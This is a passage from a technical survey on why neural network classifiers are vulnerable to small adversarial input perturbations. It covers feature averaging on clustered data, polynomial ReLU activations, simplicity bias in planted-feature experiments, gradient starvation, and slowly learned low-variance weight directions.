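| Averaged, two ReLU neurons | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| One ReLU neuron per cluster, no bias | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| One neuron per cluster, ReLU output cubed | 0.71 | 0.71 |

When the neurons have no bias, an attacker can activate every neuron of the opposite class with tiny changes to the network's input, as in the earlier bias-free network. Cubing makes these small responses negligible, since a neuron with an input of 0.05 contributes only 0.000125.

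Accuracy and robustness do not conflict on this data. Min and Vidal show that the most accurate possible classifier sums $\exp(d\,x\cdot\mu_q/\alpha^2)$ over the positive clusters and subtracts the corresponding sum over the negative clusters, where $\alpha^2/d$ is the noise variance per coordinate. The largest exponential dominates each sum, so the classifier in effect gives each input the label of the nearest cluster centre. When this variance is small, the classifier's robust radius is close to 0.71 on almost all inputs.

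### Cluster labels as a remedy

Li and colleagues also prove that gradient descent finds a robust network if each training example is labelled with its cluster instead of as positive or negative. The network has $k$ outputs, one per cluster, each the average of a few ReLU neurons. A softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Gradient descent minimises the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a low probability for the correct cluster. For the original two-class task, the classifier sums the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracts those of the negative clusters.

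With two labels, examples from all positive clusters pull a positive neuron towards them. If each cluster has its own label instead, only examples from cluster $q$ pull the neurons of output $q$ towards them, and examples from every other cluster push those neurons away, even if they belong to the same original class. Each neuron therefore ends up close to a multiple of a single cluster centre. The exponentials in the softmax suppress weak responses, much as they do in the most accurate classifier.

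The resulting two-class classifier withstands perturbations up to $\sqrt d/10$ on almost all new inputs. This radius is optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant is again loose. The guarantee exceeds the averaged classifier's $\sqrt{d/k}$ only when there are more than 100 clusters. It also holds only later in training, after about $k^8/\eta$ steps instead of $1/\eta$.

Li and colleagues construct a network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly but is still fragile, so training labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Its neuron for cluster $q$ has weights equal to $\mu_q$ plus the sum of all centres in the same class. The neuron responds twice as strongly to its own centre as to the others in that class, so the network recognises the right cluster, but a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes the two-class decision. Gradient descent avoids this solution. Its implicit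 bias therefore helps robustness when it trains on cluster labels, although it harms robustness when it trains on two-class labels.

### Experiments with two labels and ten

Li and colleagues tested the prediction on synthetic data with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. They trained 10 neurons on 1,000 examples for 100 steps, with a step size of 0.001 and starting weights with standard deviation 0.00001. They measured the cosine of the angle between each neuron's weights and each cluster centre. With two labels, a neuron that learned the exact average of its class's five centres would have a cosine of $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$ with each of them. The trained neurons had nearly equal cosines with the centres of their own class and much smaller ones with the rest. With ten labels, each output's neurons aligned with only one centre.

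Averaging persisted with 50,000 examples, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5 or 2 instead of 1, with slightly correlated centres, and with centres whose lengths ranged from 0.6 to 1.4 times the usual value. Li and colleagues conclude that averaging does require a small step size and small starting weights. Larger starting weights do not ensure robustness, though. Frei and colleagues' theorem also covers them, provided the loss gets low enough, because a network can be fragile even if it takes several neurons together to respond to all the centres of a class.

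For natural images, they trained ResNet18 networks from scratch to separate odd digits from even ones on MNIST, and the first five classes from the last five on CIFAR-10. They compared these networks with ones trained on the usual ten labels, whose outputs they combined into a two-class decision by adding the five positive outputs and subtracting the five negative ones. The networks trained on ten labels kept higher robust accuracy on both datasets as the perturbations grew, for both Euclidean and sup-norm perturbations.

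This comparison supports finer labels as a remedy, but it does not establish that averaging made the two-label networks fragile. Ten labels carry more information and lead to a different loss, so they could improve robustness in other ways. Li and colleagues looked for averaging directly only in small networks trained on features from a larger pretrained network. In one test, they replaced the final layer of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a two-layer network of 30 hidden neurons and trained only the new part. They used the mean feature vector of each class as its centre. Neurons again averaged across classes when trained with two labels and represented single classes when trained with ten.

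They repeated this on CIFAR-10 images, using a network with 1,000 hidden neurons and features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. These features roughly form separate clusters, one per class. The results were similar, so averaging can also occur on features of natural images. These tests do not show whether it occurs in earlier layers, which work more directly with pixels.

### Changing the activation function

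Min and Vidal keep the two-class labels and change the hidden neurons instead. Their *polynomial ReLU* network has the output

$$f_p(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x)^p}{\|w_j\|^{p-1}} .$$

With $p=1$ this is an ordinary two-layer ReLU network without biases. For an input of length 1, each neuron's contribution is that of an ordinary ReLU neuron multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. With $p=3$, a neuron at 60 degrees to the input contributes a quarter as much as it would with $p=1$. Dividing by $\|w_j\|^{p-1}$ keeps the network homogeneous of degree 2, like an ordinary two-layer ReLU network.

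The activation function has its main effect early in training. If the starting weights are very small, the neurons first rotate while remaining short, and they grow substantially only afterwards. During this first phase, a positive neuron $w$ rotates towards

$$\sum_{q\,:\;w\cdot\mu_q>0} y_q\; p\,\cos^{p-1}(\mu_q,w)\;\mu_q .$$

Suppose the neuron has a cosine of 0.8 with one positive centre and 0.6 with another, and no other centre turns it on. With $p=1$, both centres pull equally hard, so the neuron rotates towards their average. With $p=2$, the pulls are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, so the combined pull points along the neuron and does not rotate it. With $p=3$, the ratio is 0.64 to 0.36, so the neuron rotates towards the first centre, whose advantage grows as the neuron gets closer. Neurons therefore start to select single clusters only when $p$ is above 2. Min and Vidal note that if $p$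 is too large, nearly all responses and gradients vanish, which would stall training.

In 2024 they supported this account with a partial analysis and experiments, and in 2025 they proved it for every $p>2$. For data with small noise, gradient flow without adversarial examples reaches a network close to

$$F^{(p)}(x)=\sum_{\text{positive}}\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_q\cdot x)^p-\sum_{\text{negative}}\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_q\cdot x)^p .$$

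The trained network withstands perturbations of size up to $\sqrt2/2$ minus a term of order $\alpha^{2/p}$ (ignoring logarithmic factors) on almost all new inputs. This radius is nearly the best possible, since no classifier can withstand perturbations of size $\sqrt2/2$.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- **Loss.** The network minimises the squared difference between its output and the label. The analysis of how neurons rotate also works for the logistic and exponential losses, but the analysis of how they grow does not yet.
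- **Starting directions.** For every cluster, some neuron must start clearly closer in angle to that centre than to the other centres of its class, and no neuron may start near a boundary between clusters. Random starting weights usually fail this condition in high dimensions, where all the cosines are close to zero.
- **Starting size.** The starting weights must be of order $\alpha^{8k}$, up to logarithms. With $\alpha=0.1$ and 20 clusters, this is around $10^{-160}$.
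- **Data.** Each cluster must contribute the same number of examples, neither too few nor more than an upper limit that grows exponentially in $1/\alpha^2$.

The conditions on the starting weights seem to be needed mainly for the proof. In an experiment with 10 clusters in 1,000 dimensions, Min and Vidal used random starting directions and a starting scale of $10^{-7}$, and gradient descent with $p=3$ still approached $F^{(3)}$ within 600 steps. The neurons took longer to settle on a cluster than when they started slightly closer to one.

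They also trained several kinds of classifier on 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the same split as in the worked case. Four were far less robust than the most accurate possible classifier: a ReLU network with 200 hidden neurons, a four-layer network, a network with tanh activations (a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1) and logistic regression, which is linear. Adding layers or using tanh was therefore not enough, but the polynomial ReLU network with $p=3$ nearly matched the most accurate classifier's robustness.

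The theory does not fully explain the encouraging results on natural images. In the 2024 experiments, Min and Vidal trained networks with 500 hidden neurons to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. As $p$ increased, robust accuracy against sup-norm attacks rose and accuracy on unperturbed images improved slightly, but the neurons did not learn individual digits. The hidden layer responded to more varied patterns at larger $p$, and Min and Vidal suggest that this explains the gain. Polynomial ReLU networks were also more robust on the ordinary ten-digit task, where the labels already identify the clusters.

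A test on Caltech256, a dataset of photographs in 256 classes, fits the theory's assumptions better. Min and Vidal extracted features with a trained ResNet152, grouped the classes arbitrarily into 10 larger ones, and trained networks with 2,000 hidden neurons on the features. Larger $p$ again gave higher accuracy and greater robustness. Like the CLIP experiment, this test used clustered features from a trained network, so it is not evidence about a deep network learning from pixels.

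### Is gradient descent at fault?

Gradient training can find a fragile network or a robust one on the same inputs, depending on the labels and the activation function, so it is misleading to blame the optimizer alone. In a 2025 experiment, Min and Vidal removed the division by $\|w_j\|^{p-1}$ from the $p=3$ network. The network could still represent the same functions, because adjusting the output weights $v_j$ can make up for the change. But stochastic gradient descent now found a fragile classifier, even though the only difference was how the weights encoded the function.

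The size of the starting weights also mattered. When Min and Vidal raised the standard deviation of these weights from 0.01 to 0.5, even the normalised $p=3$ network was fragile, although it fit all 20,000 training examples. They connect this with earlier work by Melamed and co-authors on data close to a low-dimensional subspace. Training has little effect on weights in directions where the data hardly vary, so large random weights in those directions can survive, and an attacker can exploit them.

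A calculation with the 20 clusters helps explain why the activation function matters so much. The KKT theorems concern networks with short weight vectors, so the calculation compares activation functions by the smallest total squared length of the weights that gives every centre a signed output of 1.

| Power $p$ | One averaged neuron per class | One neuron per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 | 40 |
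| 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 128.4 | 40 |

To output 1 at a centre, a neuron with cosine $\cos\phi$ to that centre needs a squared length of at least $2/\cos^p\phi$, counting its output weight. The averaged neurons have cosines of $1/\sqrt{12}$ and $1/\sqrt8$ with their centres. Each can serve a whole class, so when $p=1$ averaging needs less total squared length than using a separate neuron for each centre. When $p=3$, the small cosines increase the required length so much that separate neurons need less in total. A preference for short weight vectors therefore favours the fragile, averaged solution with ordinary ReLU neurons ($p=1$) and the robust, separate-neuron solution with cubed ones ($p=3$).

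Gradient descent is still partly responsible, because with two-class labels and ordinary ReLU neurons, a robust network exists and gradient descent fails to find it. Optimizing the parameter margin better would not help, since the ReLU network with the largest parameter margin is also a KKT point and Frei and colleagues' theorem applies to it. Min and Vidal could choose a suitable activation function because they knew the clusters were nearly orthogonal. On other data, the same function might favour the wrong features.

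### A robust limit approached slowly

Even if training has a robust limit, it may take extremely long to get close. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, prove this for a network with only two neurons and two training points. The inputs are single numbers. The point −1 has label −1, the point 1 has label +1, and the network is

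$$N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x+b_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x+b_2).$$

Training adjusts all four numbers to reduce the exponential loss. The best decision boundary is at 0, which gives both points a robust radius of 1. Once the average loss is below 0.5, gradient flow converges in direction to a network with this boundary, so here the implicit bias leads to the most robust classifier.

Smorodinsky and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent has the same limit, but for almost every starting point with a loss below 0.5, the gap between the current radius and 1 shrinks only as $1/\ln t$. This holds for any fixed step size up to 0.5. To their knowledge, this is the first explicit lower bound on how slowly the robust radius converges in a nonlinear model.

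The reason is that the boundary has a lasting offset that only growing weights can shrink. After an initial period, each neuron responds to only one of the two points. Every step then adds the same amount to $w_1$ and $b_1$, so their difference never changes. For the second neuron, $w_2$ falls by as much as $b_2$ rises, so their sum never changes. The boundary is at

$$x^\star=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

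The two neurons' outputs on their own points gradually become equal, and the numerator approaches half the sum of the constants $w_1-b_1$ and $w_2+b_2$. That limit is nonzero for almost every initialization. The denominator grows only like $\ln t$, because the gradient of the exponential loss shrinks as the outputs grow.

For example, start with $w_1=2.8$, $w_2=-0.4$ and both biases at zero, and use a step size of 0.1. The update rules then give these values:

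| Steps | Distance of the boundary from 0 | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| $10^4$ | 0.140 | 0.860 |
| $10^8$ | 0.068 | 0.932 |
| $10^{16}$ | 0.033 | 0.967 |

The boundary starts in the best place, moves away as the neurons grow at different rates, and then returns very slowly. Halving the remaining error requires squaring the number of steps, as with linear classifiers, and the rows from $10^4$ to $10^{16}$ follow this pattern closely.

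Smorodinsky and colleagues also ran gradient descent from 10,000 random starting points with zero biases. Only 2,368 runs reached a low loss, mostly because the others started with at least one weight of the wrong sign. In about 10% of the successful runs, the limit of the numerator had an absolute value of at least 1. In those runs, bringing the boundary within 0.01 of its best position would take more than $10^{40}$ steps.

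In the example, this delay leaves the radius only 14% below its maximum after 10,000 steps. By contrast, averaging over 20 clusters reduces the radius at the centres by 68%, from 0.71 to 0.22, and more training with the same labels and neurons does not restore it. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, because the same slow dynamics can arise in a part of the network, but their proof covers only two neurons. The delay also depends on the loss. With the exponential loss, the weights have to grow forever, whereas the squared loss in Min and Vidal's theorem has a finite target, so a network can get close to its robust solution quickly.

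## Experiments with planted simple and complex features

Theorems about clustered data identify the features that a two-layer network learns, but they do not cover deep networks. An experimenter can test any network by building data that contain a simple feature and a complex one, each sufficient to predict the label, and checking which of them the trained network uses. Networks in these experiments usually rely on the simple feature alone. How much this reduces robustness depends on the margin of each feature and on the norm used to measure the attacker's perturbations.

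### The design

Shah and colleagues built synthetic inputs from one-dimensional blocks. In a *linear* block, positive examples have values between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them. In a *k-slab* block, the two classes occupy $k$ alternating intervals, so separating them takes $k-1$ thresholds. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible using that feature alone.

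A typical input has 50 coordinates, one simple and 49 complex. Shah and colleagues also apply a random rotation so that no single input value reveals the simple feature. In their image version, each input shows a handwritten digit, the simple feature, above a photograph of a vehicle, the complex feature. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck.

To find out which feature a network uses, they randomise one feature at a time. In each test input, they replace the feature's value with the value from another randomly chosen input and leave everything else unchanged, including the label. The new value looks normal but carries no information about the label. If the network's performance falls to chance, it depended on that feature, whereas unchanged performance means the network did not use the feature.

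### Which feature the networks use

The scores below measure how well a network's outputs rank positive examples above negative ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

| Simple feature | Complex features | Score, simple feature randomised | Score, complex features randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear block | 49 five-slab blocks | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| Five-slab block | 49 seven-slab blocks | 0.50 | 1.00 |
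| Digit | Vehicle photograph | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The ranges cover fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on the synthetic data, and four standard image classifiers, including ResNet50 and DenseNet121, on the stacked pictures. Randomising the complex features barely changed even the size of the outputs. The networks could learn these features when the simple feature was absent. The same number of examples was then enough for 100% accuracy on the slabs, and GoogLeNet, another of the image classifiers, reached 95.4% on the vehicles alone.

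The preference for simple features persisted when Shah and colleagues used 249 complex features, other digits and vehicles, other activation functions, dropout, weight decay, the optimizers Adam and RMSProp, or starting weights between a tenth and ten times the usual size. But when they started from a network that already used slabs and trained it on data with a linear coordinate, it used both slabs and the linear coordinate. If they first mixed that network's weights with at least an equal share of random ones, it used only the linear coordinate after training.

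The bias can also reduce ordinary accuracy. In one dataset, the linear coordinate predicted the label 95% of the time, while each seven-slab coordinate predicted it perfectly. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings for each of six networks. The best versions still relied on the linear coordinate, and their test accuracy was only 94–95%.

### What the simple boundary costs

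A dataset of three points shows how this preference can reduce robustness. The first coordinate is linear and the second is a three-slab feature.

```
 x2
  1         |   +
            |
  0     −   |
            |
 −1         |   +
       −a   0   a    x1
```

The positive points are $(a, 1)$ and $(a, -1)$, and the negative point is $(-a, 0)$. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ has its boundary at $x_1 = 0$, and one that uses only $x_2$ has its boundary at $|x_2| = 0.5$. The most robust classifier has the boundary $2a x_1 + |x_2| = 0.5$, which lies halfway between the negative point and each positive one. The table gives each classifier's Euclidean input margin, which is the same at all three points.

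| Features used | Input margin, $a = 0.1$ | Input margin, $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear only | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Slab only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.51 | 1.12 |

A classifier that relies on the linear coordinate loses four fifths of the attainable margin when $a = 0.1$. When $a = 1$, the linear coordinate has the larger margin, and a classifier that relies on it loses only 11%.

In the 50-coordinate datasets, every feature has the same margin of 0.1, so a classifier that uses only one loses robustness by ignoring the other 49. Because Euclidean distance combines across coordinates, a classifier that used all 50 features could withstand Euclidean perturbations up to $0.1\sqrt{50} = 0.71$. Simplicity bias does not reduce robustness to sup-norm perturbations in the unrotated coordinates, where the extra features would not help because an attacker can move every coordinate by 0.1 at once.

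Shah and colleagues' attacks fit the Euclidean calculation. They searched for a single perturbation that would fool a network on many inputs, and at least 99.3% of the perturbation's budget went to the simple feature. Different architectures trained on the same synthetic data had nearly the same perturbation, which explains why perturbations transfer between them. The clustered-data theorems give a similar explanation, in which the shared direction comes from the training data.

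### Ensembles and adversarial training

Averaging the outputs of several networks helps only if the networks make different mistakes. When all the features were five-slabs, separately trained networks used different ones, and ensembles of five and ten improved accuracy by about 15% and 20%. When the data contained a linear coordinate that predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, all the networks used it and made the same mistakes. Ensembles of up to ten networks stayed at 75% accuracy, although the data also contained slabs that predicted the label perfectly.

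To test adversarial training, Shah and colleagues built data with ten simple and ten complex coordinates. The best classifier using only the simple coordinates had a Euclidean margin of 0.30, while the best classifier using all twenty had a margin of 0.62. Networks with 1,000 neurons per layer reached 100% robust accuracy for perturbations up to 0.25, using only the simple features. At 0.30 and above, where robustness also required the complex features, training failed and accuracy was 50%. Adversarial training made the networks combine several simple features but did not make them use complex ones.

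The results on stacked pictures are harder to attribute to simplicity bias. At a sup-norm budget of 0.3, standard training gave robust accuracy of at most 0.1%, while adversarial training gave 98–99%. Shah and colleagues report that the adversarially trained networks still ignored the vehicles. If so, the digits alone are enough for high robustness, and the standard networks must have failed because of how they used the digits, not because they ignored the vehicles. This conclusion is tentative because one set of figures seems to be mislabelled. It gives about 50% accuracy after randomising the vehicles, which would mean that the networks depended on them.

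### Why the linear feature wins early in training

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a two-layer ReLU network with $k$ hidden neurons. The first coordinate of each input equals the label, $x_1 = y$. The second is 0 for negative examples and randomly +1 or −1 for positive ones. The other $d-2$ coordinates are Gaussian noise. The output weights stay fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt k$, and gradient descent trains the hidden weights on the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-u)$, where $u$ is the label times the network's output.

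After about $4/\eta$ steps of size $\eta$, every neuron's weight on the linear coordinate has magnitude close to $2/\sqrt k$. The neuron's weight on the slab coordinate is smaller by a factor of order $\sqrt d$, up to logarithms. The network labels almost all new inputs correctly.

The difference comes from how the examples combine in the gradient. Every example that activates a neuron pushes that neuron's linear weight in the same direction, because $y x_1$ is always 1. On the slab coordinate, positive examples at +1 and −1 push in opposite directions. If the neuron's slab weight is close to zero, both kinds activate the neuron about equally often, and the pushes cancel. The linear weight therefore grows steadily while the slab weight stays close to its tiny starting value. By the time the slab weight could grow, the signed outputs are close to 1, where the hinge loss gradient becomes zero.

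Shah and colleagues state that the theorem holds even when the linear coordinate has a much smaller margin than the slab. Their proof covers only the values above, which correspond to $a = 1$ in the three-point example, where the linear coordinate has the larger margin. The cancellation does not depend on $a$, so the result may well extend to smaller gaps. But a weaker linear coordinate takes longer to fit the data, which gives the slab weight more time to grow.

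The proof also does not explain why networks rely on a five-slab feature over a seven-slab one, because both features are symmetric about zero and so the gradient contributions cancel for both.

### Gradient starvation

A feature that is learned slowly at first can fall further behind once the network fits the data with another one. With the logistic loss, an example whose signed output rises from 0 to 5 contributes about 75 times less to learning any feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for a case where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones in this way.

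*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) illustrates the effect with two crescent-shaped classes in the plane and a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons. When the crescents interlock, the network uses both coordinates and learns a curved boundary. When they are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate them by a margin of 0.1, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary lies very close to some training points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, Adam and other architectures did not restore the curved boundary.

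Their theorem covers a linearised network, one whose output changes linearly with its weights during training. When two features overlap slightly in the training examples, making the stronger one even stronger lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. As a remedy, they replace weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs, called *spectral decoupling*. In the linearised model, this removes the interaction through which one feature suppresses the other.

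The spectral decoupling penalty was tested on coloured digits whose colour usually predicted the label in training but usually predicted the wrong label at test time. Test accuracy was 23.7% with standard training and 68.4% with the penalty. The network trained with the penalty still learned the colour but made less confident predictions from it, so the shape of the digit could override it. The settings were tuned on the test data, so the gain may be overstated.

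On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the penalty raised accuracy under attack from 30.1% to 67.7%, while accuracy without an attack stayed near 93%. This suggests that an avoidable effect of the standard loss contributes to fragility on natural images. The result is weaker evidence that missing features are the cause, because no one planted features in these photographs and measured their use. Penalising the outputs may also flatten the loss and make it harder for a gradient-based attack to follow, in which case accuracy under such an attack would overstate the gain in robustness.

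### Does a longer run remove the bias?

Shah and colleagues usually stopped training when the loss fell below 0.01, or after 500 epochs. The networks might have used the complex features if trained for much longer, and there is some reason to expect this in the three-point example.

Suppose $a = 0.1$. A network that depends only on $x_1$ must raise its output by 2 over a distance of 0.2, so its slope must be at least 10 somewhere. In a two-layer ReLU network, this requires weights with a total squared length of at least 20. The function $2|x_2| - 1$ also fits all three points, and a network can represent it with a squared length of 10, counting biases. The network with the largest parameter margin therefore cannot rely on the linear coordinate $x_1$ alone. If training produces a network that does, it must have stopped early or ended at a different KKT point.

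Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, prove that training can end at a simple solution whose parameter margin is not the largest possible. They study networks of leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a constant α between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. The networks have no biases and are trained by gradient flow on the logistic loss, starting from very small weights.

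Their more favourable result concerns linearly separable data in which every input $x$ has a counterpart $-x$ with the opposite label. On such data, every network with the largest parameter margin computes a linear function, because replacing a neuron with a pair whose weights have opposite signs makes the function linear without lowering the parameter margin. Gradient flow also converges to this function, with probability at least $1 - 2^{-(m-1)}$ for $m$ neurons, if the starting weights are small enough. This function is the most robust linear classifier against Euclidean perturbations, though a nonlinear one may be more robust. The symmetry also rules out a slab feature that predicts the label by itself, since such a feature gives $x$ and $-x$ the same label.

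Without the symmetry, the outcome can be much worse. Take any linearly separable dataset whose most robust linear separator is the unit vector $w^*$, and choose a unit vector $w_\perp$ at right angles to it. Lyu and colleagues add three positive examples:

$$H w^*, \qquad \epsilon w^* + K w_\perp, \qquad \epsilon w^* - K w_\perp .$$

If $H$ and $K$ are large enough and ε is small enough, gradient flow very probably converges to a network whose decision boundary is the hyperplane $w^* \cdot x = 0$. This network has a smaller parameter margin than some nonlinear network.

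The loss of input margin can be very large. If the original points are a positive one at $(1,0)$ and a negative one at $(-1,0)$, with $K = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the straight boundary is only 0.01 away from two of the added points. A nearest-neighbour classifier withstands any perturbation shorter than 1 at every point, because the only negative point is at least 2 away from all the positive ones. If these values are extreme enough for the theorem to apply, even unlimited training leaves the network about 100 times less robust than the nearest-neighbour classifier.

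This answers the objection that networks choose the simple feature only because it has the larger margin. That may be true on some planted data, but the theorem covers cases where the straight boundary has a much smaller margin than another classifier. But the three added points are artificial, so we can't tell from the theorem how often this happens in practice.

### Simplicity as dependence on a few directions

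The planted-feature design works only if the experimenter knows what the features are. Morwani and colleagues propose a definition that does not require this knowledge. Let $P$ project inputs onto a small number of directions, and let $P_\perp$ keep everything else. A network $f$ shows their form of simplicity bias if

$$f(Px + P_\perp x') \approx f(x)$$

for typical inputs $x$ and $x'$, and if a separate network trained only on $P_\perp x$ can still predict the label accurately. In other words, replacing almost everything in the input with parts of another input barely changes the output, although the replaced parts contain useful information.

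They prove that this happens for infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks on a broad family of datasets. The coordinates are independent once the label is known, and a single threshold at zero separates the classes on exactly one of them, with margin γ. On each of the others, negative examples can take the value 0 and positive ones the values −1 and +1. If γ is at least 1 and gradient flow from small starting weights converges, the final network is proportional to

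$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\gamma x_1 + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-\gamma x_1 + 1).$$

The network does not use any of the other coordinates, however many there are. The proof uses an earlier result that such wide networks reach the largest parameter margin. The condition on γ requires the linear coordinate to have at least twice the margin of any other single coordinate, so the theorem does not cover a simple feature with a small margin.

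Even so, the loss of robustness can be large. Suppose γ is 1 and there are 96 other coordinates with values very close to ±1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. Opposite classes are then about $\sqrt{4 + 96} = 10$ apart, so a classifier could have a Euclidean robust radius of about 5, but the trained network has a radius of 1. A feature can have a larger margin than any other single feature but a much smaller one than all of them together. The same network is as robust as possible against sup-norm attacks.

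Morwani and colleagues tested the definition on natural images as well as on the stacked pictures. They passed the images through a frozen ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, then trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons on its 2,048 output features. They took the directions in $P$ from the dominant directions of the hidden weights.

| Dataset | Directions in $P$ | Accuracy | Accuracy, all other directions swapped | Accuracy, $P$ swapped |
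|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| Stacked digits and vehicles | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |

A few directions out of 2,048 therefore determined most decisions. Swapping the rest still changed the networks' outputs by 25–39% in relative terms. With larger starting weights, the hidden weights did not concentrate on a few directions, but Morwani and colleagues still found small projections that predicted most decisions.

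They then trained a second network on the inputs with the first network's directions removed. The two networks made more varied mistakes than two ordinary ones. Averaging their outputs improved resistance to Gaussian noise in the features, but this does not establish resistance to adversarial perturbations.

These experiments partly answer the objection that planted features are artificial. The images are natural, but the small network's inputs are features that a larger network has already learned. A single direction in that feature space need not correspond to a single visual feature such as colour. A linear two-class classifier always depends on only one direction, even if it combines all 2,048 features. A classifier can therefore meet the definition by depending on few directions while still using many features in the ordinary sense.

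### Simplicity bias and feature averaging

This distinction explains how simplicity bias is compatible with feature averaging, even though simplicity bias seems to make a network ignore most features and averaging makes each neuron respond to many. An average of many features is a single direction in input space, and a boundary that uses only that direction is as simple as one that uses a single coordinate.

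In the earlier example with 12 positive and 8 negative clusters, the averaged classifier responds to all 20 centres but depends on only two directions, the sums $S_+$ and $S_-$ of the centres in each class. Its boundary is essentially one flat piece. A nearest-centre classifier needs 96 pieces, one for each pair of clusters from opposite classes, so the averaged classifier is simpler by Shah and colleagues' measure.

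It also meets Morwani and colleagues' definition. If we remove the two directions $S_+$ and $S_-$ from every input, the centres of each class average to zero, so no linear classifier can separate the classes. But centres from opposite classes are still $\sqrt{11/12 + 7/8} = 1.34$ apart, so a nearest-centre classifier on what remains would have a robust radius of 0.67, three times the averaged classifier's 0.22. The averaged classifier ignores this remaining part of the input, and using it requires a nonlinear boundary, as a slab does.

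These results may share a cause in the early stage of training. Lyu and colleagues show that on their symmetric data, small neurons first turn towards the mean of each input multiplied by its label, or directly away from it. In the planted-feature theorem, this mean lies along the linear coordinate, because the slab's values average to zero. On the clusters, it is proportional to $S_+ - S_-$. The direction a linear classifier would find first can therefore be one coordinate or a mixture of many, depending on the data.

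A linear feature with a given Euclidean margin is more vulnerable to sup-norm attacks when it is spread over many coordinates. If a feature with margin 0.1 occupies one coordinate, its sup-norm radius is 0.1. After a random rotation in 50 dimensions, its weights spread over all the coordinates, and the sup-norm radius is typically about 0.018. The Euclidean radius is 0.1 in both cases.

Encouraging a network to use more features could make it more robust on the planted data, where every input contains all the features. It could still leave the network fragile on the clustered data, where the averaged network already uses every feature. Each clustered input contains only one centre, and a more robust network would respond to that centre and ignore small components along the others.

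## Measurements along low-variance and non-discriminative input directions

Planted features and clusters show how a network uses information in its training data. The first layer also has weights for input directions in which the data vary little or not at all. These weights can stay near their random starting values, and Min and Vidal used this to explain why their network with large starting weights was fragile. But researchers who measured trained networks direction by direction found large input margins along directions that carry no information about the label. The two findings mostly concern different directions, and weight decay probably explains much of the remaining difference.

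### Frozen and slowly learned weights

A first-layer neuron in a fully connected network depends on the input $x$ only through $w \cdot x$, so the gradient with respect to $w$ on one example is a scalar multiple of $x$. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds a linear combination of training inputs to $w$, and any component of $w$ orthogonal to all of them never changes. In MNIST, for example, some pixels near the edge are zero in every image, so their weights keep their initial values. The argument holds for any depth and batch size, but an optimizer that rescales each coordinate separately can produce updates outside the span of the training inputs.

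If the data vary only slightly along a direction, the weight along it changes slowly. Suppose a linear model is trained by gradient descent on half the mean squared error, with inputs centred on zero. Along a principal direction with variance $v$, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the gap between the current weight and the best weight by $1-\eta v$. With a step size of 0.1, 1,000 steps shrink the gap along a direction of variance 1 to $0.9^{1000}$, or about $10^{-46}$, of its initial size. Along a direction of variance 0.001, $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%, of the gap remains. A larger step size can speed up learning along low-variance directions, but training diverges if $\eta v$ exceeds 2 in any direction.

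Photographs have many low-variance directions. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found that 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 principal directions hold 95% of its variance. The remaining directions have, on average, about 1/250 as much variance each as those 216.

A made-up example illustrates how weights left over from initialization can reduce robustness. Let $x$ have 784 coordinates, each +1 or −1, so that its length is 28. The points $x$ and $-x$ have labels +1 and −1. A linear classifier starts from random weights, each with variance 1/784, so the weight vector has length about 1. Gradient descent changes only the component along $x$. The best possible Euclidean robustness radius is 28.

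| Signed output | Logistic loss | Euclidean robust radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 9.4 |
| 60 | about $10^{-26}$ | 25.4 |

At a loss of 0.000045, which is already low for ordinary training, the radius is still only a third of the best one.

The slow convergence that Smorodinsky and colleagues proved for two neurons has the same cause. If we treat the bias as a weight on an extra input fixed at 1, the constants that keep the boundary off centre are weight components orthogonal to the one training point each neuron responds to.

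### The low-dimensional-subspace theorem

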